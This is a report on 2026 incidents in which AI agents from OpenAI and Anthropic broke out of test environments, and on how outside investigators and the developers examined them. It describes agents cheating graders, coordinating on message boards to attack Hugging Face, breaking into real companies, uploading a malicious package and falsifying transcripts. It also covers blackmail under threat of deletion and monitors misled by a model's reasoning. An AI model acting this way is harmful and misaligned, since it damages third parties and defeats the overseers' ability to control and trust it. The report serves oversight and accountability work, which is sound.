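Even with full access, an investigator could easily misread an agent's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a summary by researchers of their own technical paper, calls the study of this problem model forensics. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

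The researchers call a harmful action misaligned if the model knew it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. They also collected ten cases in which worrying behaviour had a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had taken the planted material for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore, though its response looked like deception to protect its maker.

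In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

Some of these "benign" explanations still describe dangerous behavior. A model that blackmails people in 18% of runs is dangerous even if the prompt accounts for most of the original effect. In a third case, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because it prioritized completing the user's task over avoiding the risks. That explanation rules out a secret plan, but a model that broke into a server for this reason would still harm the server's owner.

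In this method, investigators start by reading the chain of thought for possible explanations of the model's behavior. For each explanation, they work out what else should be true if it were correct, then test that by changing the situation or resampling part of the transcript. They first ask whether the model acted intentionally, then whether it knew the developer would disapprove.

In one worked example, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its changes. The check looked for type errors, places where code uses the wrong kind of data. Because the library already contained many of them, the check blocked the model's own work. The model could either fix all the errors or get around the check, which would violate its instructions. It got around the check in 13% of runs, often after writing remarks such as "Fixing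 the errors would be a lot of work".

The researchers suspected that the model was avoiding effort, and tested this in three ways:

1. They reduced the number of errors. If the model was avoiding work, it should take the workaround less often when there was less to do. The rate fell smoothly, as expected.
2. They described the situation to the model as if it concerned someone else. If it had sincerely believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice. It never did.
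3. They let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround. The researchers found no sign that it did so more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

They concluded that the model was really being lazy, but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They acknowledged that the third test may have failed for other reasons. The model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide what it had done.

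That last possibility matters because an agent can knowingly break a rule without trying to conceal it. The OpenAI agent that called its attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued comes close to the researchers' definition of misalignment, whether or not it hid anything. But its written reasoning may not reflect what drove it. The best available check is to run experiments, such as resampling, which Anthropic later used on the transcripts of its own incidents.

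Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from the 2026 incidents. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes one who blames the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, points out in the same article that agents at several companies repeatedly took useful routes that their operators had not authorised. Both can be right about the same incident, because a careless test may leave an unauthorised route open and training determines how readily the model takes it.

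Investigators also need to be able to recreate the incident for these experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping at least the full message history and copies of the file system. This works reasonably well for an agent that stayed inside its test environment, but less well for one that attacked a live service, since Hugging Face can't be expected to reopen its security holes for a second attempt. Investigators could use another language model to imitate the service's responses, but the agent might notice the difference.

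### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers can object that such investigations would expose trade secrets and information useful to attackers. The reviews of 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers can manage this risk by letting the evaluator read everything and publishing an edited version. METR thought Anthropic had good reason to redact all five passages it withheld in 2026, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little harm. Incident evidence is harder to handle because raw transcripts, unlike risk reports, aren't written for publication and may include stolen passwords, a victim's private data or unfixed software flaws. These are good reasons to delay or edit publication, but they don't justify keeping the transcript from an investigator.

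A second worry is that the evaluator will fail to keep the material secure. This is a fair concern, since METR accidentally exposed a database in May and reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year. METR doesn't believe anyone obtained sensitive information in either incident. One solution is for investigators to examine the evidence on the developer's premises. Ezell and colleagues suggest this for severe incidents, and Apollo Research argues for permanently embedded evaluators, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

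Companies have already tried this on a small scale. In an exercise published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring for weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, with one investigator from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Anthropic went further that month by giving METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But investigators may leave without copies of the evidence, which makes it harder for others to check their findings.

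If one team spent a month on each of the 44 incidents in the *Frontier Risk Report*, it would need almost four years, which is a good reason not to investigate everything. METR therefore reserves deep investigations for the worst cases. The forensics researchers also warn that monitoring systems must produce few false alarms, or investigators will spend their time on harmless events. For a serious intrusion, though, a few weeks of work by a small team is a modest expense for a company that trains frontier models.

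Finding people who can do the investigating may be harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes model forensics as a new field with too little investment, in which nobody yet knows which techniques work. Most earlier research on the inner workings of models covered single answers, not agents that act over many steps. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, and the same few outside organisations appear in most of the 2026 cases.

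The forensics researchers propose sending the most suspicious incidents to AI investigators as well as human ones. They think a weaker model could learn a lot about a stronger one by testing it in many slightly different situations, though they do not expect this to work on a superintelligent model. They also worry about models whose reasoning becomes harder to read. A monitor might still be able to answer specific questions about such a model's behaviour, but investigators would lose their main source of ideas about which questions to ask.

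## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. The three started work at OpenAI's offices that evening and expected to stay for two days, but they ended up making three visits totaling six days. They published their report on August 26.

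### The terms

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from the $400,000 of free model use. They read transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. They had asked to speak to people investigating the incident, so the interviews revealed more about the agents than about the staff who had run the tests.

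The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These closely resemble questions in the proposal that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. This was a good question, though OpenAI had an interest in the answer because a flawed test would explain part of what its agents did.

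The agreement left out the harder questions in METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They did not examine whether the agents had used the message board to attack organisations other than Hugging Face.

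These exclusions also made it harder to answer the questions that were still in scope. For example, one OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases. That could explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board, but checking it would have required looking into training, which was out of scope.

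OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered. The period began on June 26, when OpenAI says a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory, and ended on July 13, when OpenAI says the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' scope.

Almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI told them it had erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy. At their request, OpenAI shared one older transcript, from the agent it believed was the first to gain administrator control. In that transcript, the agent discovers a message board that other agents are already using. The report therefore describes in detail how agents reinvented the practice on July 8, but not how it first arose.

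### How the evidence grew

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day of the first visit, a copy of the main board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments, because agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

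In the draft they submitted on August 1, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They had spent almost no time with the full copy of the board and did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. OpenAI later explained that it had searched for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search is good at finding agents that carried out the break-in, but it can easily miss agents that helped less directly.

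On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen all the relevant activity. They presented the list as optional. To save time, they were willing to finish with the data they had, provided they could clearly describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the complete data. It invited the investigators back for August 5 and 6 to ask about the existing datasets and continue their analysis.

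During the second visit, the investigators measured how much was missing from their transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for only three of the 15 messages. Fifteen messages is a very small sample, but OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace only 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

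OpenAI then collected a larger set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. This set contained every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the main message board's address together with the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were already in the earlier set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Because the search used a fixed rule, nobody at OpenAI had to judge which transcripts were relevant, and the investigators knew exactly what the search could miss.

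The larger set also corrected a basic misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a term that appeared all over the message board. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' large projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work on the board. If they had published after the first visit as planned, they would have missed one of the most important participants.

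### Tracing 100 messages

To check how complete the new set of transcripts was, the investigators drew another random sample of 100 messages from the board, all from July 7 to July 13. They had an AI model search the transcripts for where an agent wrote each message. The board held messages from every agent that had posted there, whether or not OpenAI had supplied that agent's transcript, so a message whose author couldn't be found would suggest a missing transcript.

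For 93 of the messages, the model found the exact command that posted each one. For six others, it found the likely author but not the command. In some of these cases, the transcript ended before the agent posted the message, and in others, the transcript was missing the activity that produced it. The model could not identify an author for one message.

The investigators drew two conclusions:

- They had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, because they could identify the author of 99 messages out of 100.
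- They had a record of a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because they could find the command for only 93.

A sample of 100 supports the first conclusion, but only narrowly. If the true share had been exactly 95%, about 4% of such samples would still have shown 99 or more. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' environments had reset, was broadly consistent with the second conclusion.

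However, the test covers only the main board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board would not appear in the sample of messages or in the search that produced the transcripts. The agents had other channels, including another board that started about five hours earlier, and they passed some files through outside services. The investigators scanned the transcripts for such channels and concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the communication. But nearly all of the transcripts came from agents that had used the main board, so the scan was unlikely to reveal agents that had used only other channels.

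### What the agents did

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents communicated through the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Most of these agents started with ExploitGym tasks. The instructions told each agent to break into a program through one specific flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. This detail partly fills the gap that Forlini criticised in OpenAI's own report, though readers still have only a summary of the prompt. The warning also makes it harder to argue that the agents simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. The investigators found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended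 part of its task.

The benchmark contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to Artifactory and then to each other. But OpenAI's models had together failed to solve only about 22% of the tasks. If the estimate is right, the models had probably received credit for some tasks that have no legitimate solution, which suggests that some had cheated successfully before.

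To study motives, the investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the ranking of motives is more reliable than the exact numbers.

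Some agents put the group's interests ahead of their own tasks. To learn how the grader worked, coordinating agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results. Several agreed, including one that concluded "Sacrifice rational" after reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Both of these agents were nonetheless using a system that the group had broken into. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human. None did, and some wrote that they had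 no way to do so or that it was not their job.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not explain why, but they think some outside process stopped them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, writes that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because these agents stopped. The investigators' report supports a weaker claim, that activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI's records of its own test runs would presumably show who or what stopped the agents.

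### A model nobody could run

The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

As a result, the report's explanations of the agents' behaviour are interpretations of the transcripts that nobody has tested by experiment. For example, impossible tasks are a convincing explanation because the agents constantly wrote about them. But an investigator with access to the model could have given it only solvable tasks and counted how often it still looked for ways to cheat. Resampling could also have shown whether a plain instruction to leave outside systems alone would have kept an agent from joining the attack.

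OpenAI had a reasonable safety argument for keeping the model locked, since it had just escaped from a test environment. But OpenAI could perhaps have allowed a few supervised runs on isolated machines. Arranging these would have taken longer than a two-day visit allowed, but the investigation lasted four weeks.

### An interested reader

The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves because there were more than a thousand, and most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. These agents ran the searches, picked out passages for the humans to check and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

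The AI analysis was poor in places. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn quotes Greenblatt describing the AI analysis as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfidant, or really hard to understand". The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they expect other errors remain.

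The investigators also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to a private Hugging Face repository with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly on the grounds that the other agents on the board had approved of it.

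A more serious possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately deceived the investigators. It had cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted, and it was now judging those agents' transcripts. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. This matters most for reassuring findings, such as the report's conclusion that agents only rarely tried to deceive humans. That conclusion comes from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reader sympathetic to the agents would be inclined to reach it.

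An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own computers, would have reduced this conflict, though it would probably have been less capable. The investigators say they could not have completed a similar investigation in the same time without AI. They had the model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but even then they had little time to read the results from the full set for three of them.

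### Gaps in the records

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Each agent worked inside a container, an isolated software environment, which sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the latest part of the transcript along with the agent's memory of it. Other transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. Only on their third visit did the investigators discover that the agents had falsified transcripts on a small scale.

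Kahn asks why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. The figure seems to come from the investigators' estimate that they had records of just over 90% of the activity on the board. Resets explain part of the gap, so it does not show that OpenAI deleted or neglected to keep records.

The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in a reply from a website. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The order of events in the report is therefore reliable for busy periods but less reliable near the beginning or end of a transcript.

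For several facts, the investigators depended partly or wholly on OpenAI's word.

| What OpenAI told the investigators | What they could check |
|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no sign of redaction |
| They were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6 | They had no message-board activity from that period |
| The main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory | This fitted their impression, but they did not examine it carefully |
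| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13 | The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account supported this |

Agents may have tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, they had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have deleted or changed messages. The investigators saw failed attempts to do this in their transcripts, but they had no transcripts from after the agents gained those rights. They think it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any important way, because the agents had little reason to.

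The investigators also had to leave the raw evidence at OpenAI, so they could not check some details when they wrote up their findings elsewhere. The report describes one agent that reluctantly decided to run an experiment likely to ruin its task, but the investigators added this case after they had left and could not confirm that the agent ran the experiment. Other footnotes give the same reason for uncertainty about who sent a message or wrote a particular line of reasoning.

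### OpenAI's hand in the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. It had the right to remove any other non-public information from the report. The investigators sent OpenAI a first draft on August 1 and a heavily revised version after each later visit. OpenAI commented on every draft and sent redactions on the later ones. It sent the last redactions two days before publication.

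OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages directly from the agents' chains of thought. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. They paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. The paraphrases preserve the general meaning but leave out the evidence readers would need to judge it for themselves. A few contain only the word "Excitement" where the agent had written some kind of exclamation. The investigators left out one passage because they were too unsure what the agent had meant.

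Other redactions covered how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, the size of the agents' computing budgets and how often containers reset. The report marks many of these redactions in the text. According to a redaction statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text.

The statement gives the investigators some protection. If OpenAI had removed an important finding and refused to let them mention the gap, they could have said at the top of the report that something important was missing. That would have made OpenAI look bad, so the company had a reason to compromise. But readers must rely on the investigators' judgement of what was important, and the statement covers only information that OpenAI removed. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response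 to other feedback from OpenAI, and readers cannot tell which passages were changed.

OpenAI could read the investigators' drafts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. OpenAI acknowledges that the investigators' assessment informed its own analysis. Agreement between the two reports, for instance on the agents' interest in the grader, is therefore not independent confirmation.

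In a footnote, the investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. The report's criticisms of OpenAI are therefore probably best read as a minimum.

### The dispute over independence

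Much of the criticism concerned the investigation's scope. Kahn asks why OpenAI kept the investigators away from the agents' earlier escapes and from the events after the attack. He also cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation this way. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI on September 9 in which the senator cites reporting by The New York Times that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed only a single week of data. The investigation formally covered 18 days, but nearly all the evidence came from a single week.

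News that broke twelve days after the report strengthened this criticism. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The agreement had excluded several questions from the investigation, including whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators mentioned that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, but the investigators could not follow this up.

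Other critics object more to OpenAI's power to set the terms than to the terms themselves. Common Dreams quotes two of them, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, with the power to compel companies to provide documents and testimony. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but that does not answer their objection, because OpenAI chose CrowdStrike too.

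Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, argues that protecting intellectual property does not justify limiting investigators' access. Inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, she says, even though their makers also have secrets to protect (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*). This is a strong argument for letting investigators see more, but a weaker one against redaction, since inspectors can't necessarily publish the secrets they see. OpenAI showed the investigators its agents' raw reasoning and mainly restricted what they could publish. Khlaaf's comparison applies better to the training data and the research model, which the investigators did not get to examine at all.

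Wijk and colleagues defend the investigation as "an excellent precedent" and thank OpenAI for sharing about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. In the full report they add that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming at an unusually busy time, and that the company twice invited them back to deal with weaknesses they had pointed out. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could run its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable headline, it could have stopped after the first two days, when the investigators had a small, hand-picked set of transcripts and no firm conclusions.

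METR and Redwood's account of OpenAI's cooperation is believable, and the report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI. But the investigators' influence came mainly from their freedom to describe what was missing. After they wrote in their August 7 draft that the selected transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, OpenAI supplied a much better set. That freedom did not help them investigate the topics that the agreement had ruled out. They listed those topics in the report, as the terms allowed, and OpenAI published its own account of training and safeguards on the same day, without METR or Redwood checking it.

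## What Anthropic published about its test incidents, and what it later corrected

OpenAI's July 21 announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic published the results in three posts. On July 30 it described three break-ins and attributed them mainly to a badly configured test. On August 31 it partly blamed the models. On September 9 it added a fourth break-in and withdrew much of its original explanation.

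### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies as Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Each run involved a single agent and lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

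In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was aimed at the exercise's fictional company, but 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name was nearly the same as a real company's. In four runs, it failed to find the flag, came across the real company online and attacked it instead. In July, Anthropic wrote that in these runs the model had extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September post, adds that in the most aggressive run the model downloaded all the users' email addresses,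 copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

The third case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched nearby machines. It assumed they were targets set up for other competitors and broke into an unrelated firm. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from quitting. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than the others, largely because the model had tried to stop.

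### Discovery, notice and publication

| Case | When it happened (2026) | Anthropic finds it | Notice to the organisation | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's machine (early Opus 4.6) | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Company with a similar name (Opus 4.7) | April or later | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Unrelated firm (research model) | April or later | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
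| Malicious package (Mythos 5) | Upload on July 18 | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on Thursday, July 23. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by Friday. It sent notices on Monday and published the following Thursday, although by then it had reached only two of the three organisations. Waiting over the weekend to send notices may have mattered to a company whose credentials were in an agent's transcript, but the delay before the review was much longer, since the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It named tests run with outside companies as the biggest gap.

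Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic contrasted this with OpenAI's incident, in which the victim had caught the attack. But other people had noticed the malicious package, without knowing who had made it. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious code in open-source software, dates from July 18, the day the package was uploaded.

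Anthropic did not name the package in July. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified it anyway, as the journalist Hakan (2026) explains in *Edition 14*. The member, who goes by Boyd, shared the finding on September 6 in a document written about a month earlier. The identification was still unconfirmed then. On September 9, the database entry gained a note saying that Anthropic's agent had created the package.

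Public records also provide a check on Anthropic's figures. In July, Anthropic wrote that the package had been online for roughly an hour. It gave the time as about 90 minutes in the first version of its September post, then corrected this a day later to less than an hour. According to Hakan, PyPI's log shows that the package went into quarantine within 18 minutes. Hakan also found 19 downloads that day, while Anthropic counted 15 systems. These numbers are compatible because the model published three versions and one system could have downloaded more than one.

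Accounts differ on what stopped the package. Anthropic wrote that PyPI's security systems had removed it automatically, whereas Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna who discovered the malware and warned others. Both could be true if PyPI's systems reacted to the expert's report.

### The search for further cases

The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including the transcript of the January incident. Anthropic discovered the gap only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR for an investigation that had not yet begun.

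Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. They included all those of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to hacking, training tasks and the logs of agents that work for other agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
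2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four by then, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is wrong that finding them required the larger search. Anthropic missed the January case in July because its search left out the relevant transcripts. Once it looked at them, it found the break-in within weeks at most. The Next Web treats the seven months it took to find this case as a sign of how expensive such knowledge is. The expense is real, but the omission added to the delay.

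The larger search makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records contain many more break-ins like these four, but it can't rule out a few. The first stage could have missed an agent that reached a real machine without leaving a recognisable address in its transcript, and Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that this stage filtered out.

The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, which a transcript can mislead. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought convinced it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reviewer in the larger search did better and identified the Mythos 5 case, but Anthropic did not publish the reviewer's instructions or an estimate of its error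 rate.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but weak check of how many it misses. A search that missed three in ten such incidents would still have about a one in four chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these cases looked like when it designed the search.

Anthropic's search had other limits. It covered many of the company's non-cybersecurity tests, but apparently not all of them. Anthropic may also have incomplete records of tests that outsiders run on their own computers, and the UK AI Security Institute itself reported the incident in its test of Mythos 5. The phrase "similar or worse severity" does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic reported some in October.

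Other AI agents may have attacked the same company as Opus 4.7. While inside the company's systems, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Anthropic does not say whether the accounts came from its own three other runs or from another developer's tests, and a search of its own transcripts could answer only part of that question.

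### What became of the July promises

In the July post, Anthropic made four promises about what it would disclose.

| Promise of July 30 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Update the post if any details changed | One small correction on August 3. The larger corrections appeared in the September post |
| Release a lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package case within a week | Released with the September 9 post, almost five weeks late |
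| Work to release more transcripts once it was able to | The September post contained only excerpts from the other cases |
| Arrange a review by METR, with access to all transcripts and sampling access to the relevant models | Still at the planning stage on August 31. Anthropic had signed an agreement by September 9 |

The August 3 correction concerned only the name of the test in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic put the new diagnosis and the fourth incident in a separate post, which left its original account intact for comparison. But someone who finds only the July post may not realise that Anthropic later changed its diagnosis.

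The late transcript is the clearest broken promise because it had a deadline. Anthropic did not mention the transcript in its August 31 post, and on September 9 it did not explain the delay. It may have needed the time to remove details that could help attackers or identify the security company, and the file is long, at 1,022 pages by Hakan's count. But when Anthropic set the deadline, it had already found the transcript and said it needed only light redaction.

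The release still disclosed a lot. Outsiders can follow the model through more than 1,800 actions and compare its reasoning with Anthropic's interpretation, whereas OpenAI had published only short excerpts. Anthropic also chose the case in which it considers its model's behaviour most worrying, so it can hardly have chosen it to make the model look good. The Opus 4.7 transcripts would be harder to publish because they contain the private data of a real company's users, but without them outsiders can't check the claim that the four runs were largely similar.

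The METR review was slow to start. On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described it as still to come, though METR and Redwood had already finished their work at OpenAI by then. When Anthropic announced the signed agreement, it mentioned METR's access to transcripts and staff, but not the sampling access it had proposed in July.

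In September, Anthropic promised to begin regularly publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. It also promised to assess the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test. On October 23, Deutscher (2026) covered what appears to be that assessment in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*.

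None of the three posts explains why the internet connection was open. In July, Anthropic attributed it to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, without saying what either side had misunderstood. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Taking responsibility this way is common in engineering, where the aim is to get people to report mistakes freely. But without an account of the misunderstanding, other developers who work with outside test companies can't tell exactly which mistake to avoid.

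### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to operational mistakes and a faulty "harness", the software that runs a test, than to misalignment. It said it had given the models a hacking task and wrongly told them they were offline, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

Some of the facts in the same post did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. It also spent much of the run trying to get an email address and a phone number to open an account, and looked for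 money to pay for the phone number. Anthropic acknowledged in July that these efforts fell short of ideal behaviour and promised more training, but it still concluded overall that the test setup was the main cause.

On August 31, Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still had not established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. It continued to stress that the false statement about internet access had contributed to their behaviour.

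By September 9, Anthropic had diagnosed two forms of misalignment. It defines biased reasoning as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's own actions, and recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic based the new diagnosis on a closer reading of the transcripts, experiments that re-ran the models from edited transcripts, and tools that examine a model's internal workings.

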